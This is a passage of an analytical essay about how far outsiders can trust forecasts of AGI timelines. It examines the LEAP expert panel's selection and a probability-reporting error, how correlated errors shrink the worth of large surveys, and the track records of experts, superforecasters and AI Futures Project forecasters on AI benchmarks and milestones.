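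Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) chose experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* by looking for people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They listed computer scientists who work on AI, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. Someone could qualify through heavily cited papers, a highly rated conference paper, work on a leading AI model, or a job at a suitable think tank. The team also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Those who joined could recommend others, who had to qualify for one of the lists or have enough academic citations.

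By these criteria, someone becomes an expert on AI's future by being prominent in a neighbouring subject, and nobody had to show that they could predict anything. The panel does include 60 superforecasters, but the Institute reports their answers separately. Murphy and colleagues have good reason to study the people governments already listen to, but that does not establish that governments are right to listen to them.

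A total of 339 experts took part in the first three surveys. After the team extended the four lists, they contained 4,013 people, of whom 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. This was less than half the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those first invited but only 8% of those who answered. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered.

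Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented ones. The corrections barely changed the overall results, which suggests that the proportions of laboratory staff and Effective Altruists in the sample did not distort them much. But weighting can only correct for measured traits. If the laboratory employees who had time for monthly surveys were less excited about AI than their busier colleagues, giving their answers more weight would not remove that bias.

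### From a median year to a probability

In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a median year of 2050 for that agreement. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or 40%, though news reports could easily shorten the forecast to "experts expect AGI by 2050".

The same calculation for the experts' other years gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in the late 2050s if it rises steadily between those years. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which means about 40% by then.

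These products are approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Imagine three panellists who put the chance of agreement this century at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it happens this century, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panellist's two answers gives about 86%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. With other answers, the product of the medians could be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute could avoid this error by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

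The question asks how the panel will vote, so someone who is certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 should still answer less than 100% if they expect half the panel to keep raising the standard. The Institute has promised to run the panel for at least three years, so it isn't clear who would be voting in 2050.

### A vote share reported as a probability

Predictions of votes had already caused a problem in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. Panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match at the end of 2030. The average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported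 this predicted share of votes as the average expert's probability of rapid progress.

Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost sure that the candidate will win the election, so it is a mistake to treat an expected share of votes as a probability. Yarrow Bouchard noticed this mistake in the LEAP survey, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how much it could matter. Suppose a panellist puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 20% likely to choose it by mistake if it hasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

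The panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", which also makes their answers harder to interpret. Suppose that 90% would choose it if progress had been rapid, and 20% if it had not. LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average of the two percentages, weighted by how likely each is. For a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, that is 36%. A panellist who expected the panel to vote like this and answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

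No one can tell how many panellists reasoned this way. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if it asked for a plain probability. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions.

After discussing the criticism with titotal, the team corrected the paper and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, though copies of the paper with the old wording are still online. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended asking about the vote on the grounds that panellists may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the Institute can score forecasts of how they will vote. Karger also argued that the question helps separate a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the rest of the panel will think.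 titotal accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but would have asked for the plain probability as well.

Bouchard also objected that panellists had no option for less progress than the slow scenario, in which household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. The correction did not address this. Someone who expected AI to stall would still have had to predict votes among three scenarios that all went further. Calling the least ambitious scenario "slow" may also have changed what panellists thought of as normal progress.

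### Choosing other experts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, consists of people who chose to work on forecasting advanced AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

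| Group | How its members were selected | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Recent papers at leading venues | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Recent papers at leading venues | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Prominence in AI, economics, industry or policy | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
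| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Accuracy in earlier contests | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | About 40% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Choosing to work on AI forecasting | AI replacing a company's human AI researchers | More likely than not in 2027 |

The definitions explain part of the difference, since AI could take over AI research before it could match top professionals in every office job. But someone who expects the first in 2027 would probably not expect to wait until the 2050s for the second, since the automated researchers would be working on it. The timing also matters, because the LEAP panel answered about six months earlier. Even so, a newcomer who asked only the AI Futures Project would get a very different view of the next few years from one who asked only LEAP.

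According to 80,000 Hours, company leaders saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026 as of January 2025, although the leaders' definition of AGI was unclear. LEAP's experts reach 25% in the early 2040s, by the same rough interpolation as before.

Selection does not always matter this much. Within LEAP, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* reports 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups, of which 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. So people's profession seems to matter less than how they came to take part. As with Samotsvety, the AI Futures Project's early dates could reflect what its members have learned or who chose to join.

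Surveys of different groups are also hard to compare over time. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents were most optimistic about slower AI progress and 39% about faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but the two results do not show by how much, because a researcher could feel more hopeful about slower progress without wanting anyone to impose it.

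### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman showed that agreement is evidence only under a certain condition, which follows from the rule for updating probabilities. Take the student from earlier, who gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Put as *odds*, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, that is 1 to 9. When two advisers say "yes", the student should multiply these odds by one ratio for each adviser:

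odds after = odds before × P(first says yes | true) / P(first says yes | false) × P(second says yes | first said yes, true) / P(second says yes | first said yes, false)

If the first adviser is the one who is right 80% of the time, the first ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 9, the same 31% as before. If the second adviser is equally good and judges independently, the second ratio is also 4, and the student's odds should rise to 16 to 9, or 64%.

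But suppose the second adviser is a follower of the first and repeats whatever the first says. The follower will then say "yes" whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1 and the student should stay at 31%. Adding a thousand such followers would not change this. The ratio would also be 1 if the follower agreed with the first adviser only 70% of the time, as long as that rate was the same whether the claim was true or false. The follower's agreement should raise the student's confidence only if the follower would be less likely to agree when the first adviser was wrong.

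An adviser who is only partly independent can still add evidence. If the second adviser copies the first half the time and uses their own judgement otherwise, then after a "yes" from the first, they will say "yes" 90% of the time if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. A second "yes" is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, and should raise the student's confidence from 31% to 40%.

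The philosopher David Coady objects that even a devoted follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow. If so, the follower's loyalty is evidence that the adviser is reliable. Suppose the student initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be reliable or guessing, so a "yes" should raise the student's 10% estimate only to about 17%. Before hearing the answer, the student learns that the adviser has a follower who was three times as likely to follow a reliable adviser as a guesser. The student should now be 75% sure that the adviser is reliable, and a "yes" should raise the 10% estimate to about 23% instead of 17%.

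Coady is right that followers can count as evidence. But however many careful people follow the adviser, the student's estimate can't rise above 31%, because a "yes" would raise it only that far even if the student were certain the adviser was reliable. Followers also need some basis for their choice. Someone choosing a doctor may have seen the doctor's patients recover, but people who follow an AI forecaster mostly have to rely on arguments and a few short-term predictions, and some may follow a forecaster because they already liked the forecast.

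The AI Futures Project's agreement on 2027 shows how a single piece of evidence can move several forecasters. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the speed-up. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters built their own models and know the subject well, so they are not simply repeating METR. But if METR's estimate is too high, their forecasts will probably all be too early. Anyone who has already taken METR's estimate into account should give the group's agreement less weight than agreement among forecasters who worked from different evidence.

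### What thousands of correlated opinions are worth

The statisticians Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much a group of advisers is worth when they partly share their errors. Suppose that *n* advisers each estimate a number, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one adviser's error gives no indication of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. If each adviser's error has a variance of *v*, the error of their average has this variance:

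v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent advisers would have an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of advisers | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 60 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 339 | 339 | 18.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

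If the correlation *r* between respondents' errors is only 0.2, the 2,778 researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey are worth about five independent ones. LEAP's 339 experts are worth almost the same, and so are its 60 superforecasters. A group of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent advisers. Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of AGI until AGI arrives, so 0.2 is only an illustration, but researchers who read the same papers probably make related errors.

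Some specific causes of shared error are easy to find. Before LEAP's panellists predicted what share of working hours in the United States would involve generative AI by 2030, Murphy and colleagues showed them all the same starting figure, 2%. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of about 4%. If 2% was too low and panellists reasoned upwards from it, their forecasts will all tend to be too low. The Institute also shows panellists how their answers compare with everyone else's, which may help them correct mistakes but could also make their remaining errors more alike.

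Averaging still helps, because it removes the errors that people do not share. Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI in 2035 and another in 2055, and it arrives in 2065. The forecasters are wrong by 30 and 10 years, and their average, 2045, is wrong by 20. Squaring the errors, which penalises large mistakes more, gives 900 and 100 for the forecasters, a mean of 500, but only 400 for their average forecast. A group's average forecast always has a lower squared error than its members have on average, unless they all agree, in which case the two are equal. So someone who can't tell which forecaster is better should prefer the average to picking one at random.

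But both forecasters were too early, so their average was too. If each respondent's typical error is 20 years and the errors are independent, the average of 2,778 answers will typically be off by about five months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, it will typically be off by about nine years, and adding more respondents will hardly improve it. Recent forecasts suggest that shared errors are a real problem. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred.

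A large survey can look more precise than it is. The range of uncertainty around the average forecast in the AI Impacts survey narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues point out that this happened because more people answered, not because their predictions had converged. The range indicates how well the survey captured what researchers think. Anyone using the forecast to predict when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive should expect a much larger error.

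For the same reason, an outsider usually learns more from a few people with different sources of information than from another thousand with the same ones. LEAP's mix of professions could be more valuable than its size if the economists and computer scientists reached their similar forecasts separately. Researchers can look for evidence of this in the 1.7 million words that panellists have written to explain their answers. If the economists mostly cite how earlier technologies spread and the computer scientists mostly cite test results, their agreement deserves more weight than if both groups cite the starting figures that the Institute gave them.

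## How well forecasters of AI have done so far

We can measure how much AI forecasters share their errors only once we know the outcomes of some of their forecasts. The date of AGI is still unknown, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and other outcomes that become known within months or years. We now know enough of these outcomes to compare domain experts with superforecasters, and people who expect AGI soon with people who don't.

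### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for about four months. Its 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half domain experts, forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions covered the next few years and others the rest of the century.

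*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions online with members of their own group. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated again and gave new forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to encourage both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

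Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and heard the other side's arguments over several months, but the domain experts and superforecasters did not converge on the danger from AI. Ignorance of those arguments therefore can't explain their continued disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between domain experts and superforecasters as a whole, because the Institute looked for people who disagreed.

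By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is about the score of someone beaten by 97% of participants. Most people would therefore have done well to defer to either group on short-term questions like these, even though superforecasters have no professional standing in the subjects.

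The typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. People could therefore have done as well without deferring to anyone in particular. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and both suit such rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

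### Four surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
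| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One such result reveals little, as the Brier scores show. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The experts gave an AI gold medal a probability of 0.086 and scored about 0.84. The superforecasters gave it 0.023 and scored about 0.95. The worst possible score is 1, so the experts did badly and the superforecasters slightly worse. If no AI had won gold, the experts would have scored about 0.007 and the superforecasters about 0.0005, which would have put the superforecasters ahead by a much smaller margin.

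Over many such questions, the group whose probabilities are closer to the true chances gets the better score. The experts' 8.6% was therefore the better forecast if the true chance of a gold medal was above about 5.5%, halfway between the two groups' forecasts. One gold medal is weak evidence about whether the true chance was 3% or 50%.

All four results happened because language models improved faster than either group expected, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong on all four questions. The experts gave the gold medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the three test scores between 2.2 and 3.5 times. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If the results are completely linked, they are worth about as much as one of them, and favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

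The experts may also have been closer on AI because they expected fast progress from technology in general. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology too, but their forecasts for it were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

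In other contests, experts have predicted AI progress less accurately than forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organised a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and a second for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected too little progress both times, and that experts expected even less. An outsider deciding whom to trust on AI would have chosen the superforecasters based on Steinhardt's contests, but the experts based on the Institute's tournament.

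### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. It attracted 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

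| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
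| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the tests and furthest off on Cybench. The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath is partly due to two errors that cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% on the test. According to Epoch AI's analysis, the median forecast was about 30% too low before that announcement and about 10% too high after it.

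The companies' combined annualised revenue was almost twice what the median forecaster expected. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, since revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, while many forecasters who explained their answers expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Public concern hardly rose, though forecasters expected a larger increase. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did.

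Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the test scores, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which looks like good calibration, but on revenue only 58% did. However, measuring calibration requires many separate questions, and each of these percentages comes from over a hundred people answering the same one. If most of them started from the same outdated revenue figure, they would have missed together even if their ranges were sensible.

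People who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the AI tests as people who expected it later. The two groups averaged −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and a gap that small would often arise by chance. This is surprising if people expect HLMI late because they expect AI to improve slowly.

The disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil shows why that assumption can be wrong. Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, while Erdil argued publicly that it was several decades away. Much of their dispute was over what test scores mean for AGI. If both had correctly predicted a score of exactly 40% on FrontierMath, Lifland could have taken the result as a sign that AI would soon do the work of researchers. Erdil could have replied that AI will pass many tests long before it can do the jobs those tests imitate.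 RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel. An outsider would have had no more reason than before to prefer one date to the other, because both predictions would have been perfectly accurate.

Revenue is closer to what they disagree about, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Epoch AI points out that these forecasters were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they expected only half the actual revenue. This is weak evidence against the view that AI is impressive in tests but of little practical use. It isn't much evidence against Erdil's view, since $30 billion is tiny compared with what the world's employers pay for office work.

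### Milestones with dates

AI Impacts has been asking researchers about specific AI achievements for longer than most forecasters have been making predictions that can be scored. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded their forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The median forecast was too early on six milestones and too late on six. The researchers predicted the history essay for 2023, and Alexander judged that AI first managed it that year. They were badly wrong only about the video game *Angry Birds*, at which people still beat AI long after the date by which the researchers were 90% sure AI would be winning.

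The 2022 survey used the same questions and method of choosing researchers, but the forecasts were far too cautious. Nine milestones arrived before the median date, and none arrived on or after it. A poker program had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, yet three years later the median researcher expected that to happen in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so thought the question meant something harder. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more milestones that the researchers had predicted would take four to ten years.

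Alexander suggests that researchers may choose a delay that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever the year. If a task always sounds six years away, people will name 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If AI then does the task in 2023, the first forecast will look much better than the second, although both groups reasoned in the same way. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that this theory implies. Someone who had decided in 2021 to trust AI researchers because of their record since 2016 would have been relying partly on luck.

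Hobbyist and professional forecasters do better on AI questions than a crude rule, but they seem to find them hard. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's combined forecasts with a formula that uses only how often similar events have happened before. The site's forecasts scored 1.25 points better than the formula over all questions and 0.88 points better on those about AI. The margin may be smaller on AI because those questions were harder.

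### Three LEAP forecasts

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, began only in 2025, but some of its forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025, panellists predicted the best score an AI model would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

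A reader of that article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average will solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever later models do. The panel's forecast for 2026 was therefore certainly too low, but it is much less clear whether AI programming ability jumped four years ahead of schedule.

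The second forecast concerned METR's *80% time horizon*, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes 80% of the time. In April 2026 it was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the predicted increase had already happened with more than seven months to go. A few weeks earlier, Lifland had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 5.5 hours by the end of December.

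The third was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems each with a $1 million prize. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved one of them by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American noted that this was only the second of the seven to be solved.

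But the question has not formally resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises it. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a proof announced in September 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027. Mayland had noticed this rule and put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

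If the Clay Institute accepts the proof by 2030, the median expert's three forecasts will get different Brier scores. The 10% for 2027 will score a very good 0.01, because the answer will be no. The 20% for 2030 will score a poor 0.64, and the 60% for 2040 a fair 0.16. The early proof does not show that 60% was too low. Someone who gives 60% to an event by 2040 thinks it more likely than not, and has allowed for it happening in the first year. The proof is better evidence that the 20% for 2030 was too low, although some panellists may have chosen a low figure because of the waiting period rather than because they doubted AI.

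Early results can also mislead when someone checks many long-range forecasts together. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 60% chance of arriving within 15 years, and they are exactly right, with the same chance every year. About six milestones will arrive in the first year. The forecasters would then seem to have underestimated progress, because about six milestones would have come sooner than expected and none later. No milestone can miss the 15-year deadline until the 15 years are over.

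Comparing the number of early arrivals with the number the forecasters expected avoids this mistake. The AI Impacts respondents of 2022 still look too cautious on this test. If they had been well calibrated, about one in ten of the 32 milestones, or about three, would eventually have arrived before the date by which they gave it a 10% chance. Alexander found that eight already had. ChatGPT alone was responsible for five milestones, so there were fewer independent surprises than it seems, but the result is hard to dismiss as an effect of checking early.

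The Navier–Stokes proof also makes the 2016 survey look less accurate than it did when Alexander graded it in 2023. The surveyed researchers estimated that AI would not prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066. Alexander could not count that as an error because AI had not yet done it.

LEAP's panellists had disagreed widely about the mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of the more confident panellists relied on Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. A less confident panellist cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. The president knew the problems as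 well as anyone, and Hassabis had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but Hassabis was roughly right about the date. A different company solved one first, so it isn't clear how much his forecast relied on inside knowledge, but readers who ignored him because of his job would have made a worse forecast.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's record

Kokotajlo is the best-known person whose reputation rests on past forecasts. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about how AI would develop over the next five years. OpenAI hired him in 2022. Four years after the story came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that a reader could mistake the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

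That judgement came from Scott Alexander, who had by then worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. The story also gave no probabilities to score. People remember it because much of it came true, and if 100 people had written such stories, each with a 2% chance of being about right, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was. Few people wrote anything as detailed about AI in 2021, so this kind of luck probably does not fully explain the story's success. The story is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, though it does not show reliably how accurate he is.

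*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it includes numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed described in their scenario. At that speed, eight months of progress in the scenario would take about a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

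The 65% depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category first to stop it from dominating. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon trend was slightly ahead of schedule according to the forecasters' original model, but a third slower than in the graph they published, which contained an error.

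Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Part of the increase may come from AI progress speeding up, but they had also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. They deserve credit for publishing these misses, but an independent grader might have weighted them differently.

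The AI Digest survey gives a better comparison with other people. Kokotajlo was clearly better than most at predicting AI over one year, finishing 41st out of 413 ranked forecasters, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026). Among the 138 who answered before o3 appeared, he came eighth. He did worst on RE-Bench, where he expected more progress than there was. Lifland, who is Kokotajlo's colleague, decided how to score the survey, but most of the answers were publicly available numbers, which left little room for favouritism.

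Kokotajlo's forecasts of more distant events have moved a lot. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming in early 2027. By the end of 2025, his median forecast for an *automated coder*, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of programmers, was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons, which include faster growth in time horizons and the strength of a new Anthropic model.

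Kokotajlo and other well-known forecasters have tended to revise their AGI dates in the same direction at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor* (2026) found that most of the forecasters it followed postponed their dates or left them unchanged during 2025, and that all those who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Good forecasters revise in response to evidence, but a forecaster who can guess the direction of their next revision should make it now, so a group that moves the same way for months may be reacting slowly to the same news. Anyone who adopts Kokotajlo's latest date should expect it to change by a year or more.

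### From short-run accuracy to long-run trust

An outsider who uses records like these to decide whom to believe about AGI has to make three assumptions. The first is that forecasters who did well on short-term questions did so through skill. The second is that forecasting AGI takes the same skill. The third is that the forecasters used that skill to arrive at their dates for AGI. If all three hold, the forecasters with the best short-term records are also the best guides to AGI.

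Each assumption is open to doubt. With only one year of linked questions, luck could have strongly affected the results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), reviewing earlier research, notes that people who forecast exceptionally well in one subject do not necessarily do so in another. Lifland and Erdil could make identical forecasts of test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because that disagreement comes from a judgement that the test scores give no evidence about.

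After the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' beliefs about dangers up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An outsider who listened only to the most accurate quarter would have heard much the same range of opinions as one who listened only to the least accurate.

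Knowing who had been accurate in the short run did not favour either side, so short-run accuracy is a poor way of choosing between them, at least with the records available so far. Accurate forecasters could still be better at judging the long run, because people on the same side can have better or worse reasons for their view. One person might think that AI is very dangerous because of careful reasoning, and another because of a film. Nobody can find out until much later whether accurate forecasters do judge the long run better.

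The test could also have missed a modest link between forecasting skill and beliefs about AI risk. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The scores are also an imperfect measure of skill, since they come from 38 questions, many of them not about AI. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with participants' real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as only 0.15. Better forecasters may therefore lean somewhat towards one view of AI risk, but the test would probably have detected a strong tendency.

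Records would be more useful if they covered questions on which the two sides expect different answers. The 22 people in the Institute's follow-up looked for such questions, choosing ones that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The original tournament already included one, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. But if he doesn't, the experts will have given that outcome 91% and the superforecasters 99%, a difference so small that an outsider will have learned almost nothing about whom to trust.

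## Evidence that does not depend on who is an expert

An outsider who cannot tell whom to trust can turn to evidence that anyone can check, such as the number of years researchers have been trying to build AI or the yield on a government bond. This evidence rules out some forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. But using it always takes some judgement, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that judgement too, so the lack of recognised experts still matters.

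### Base rates

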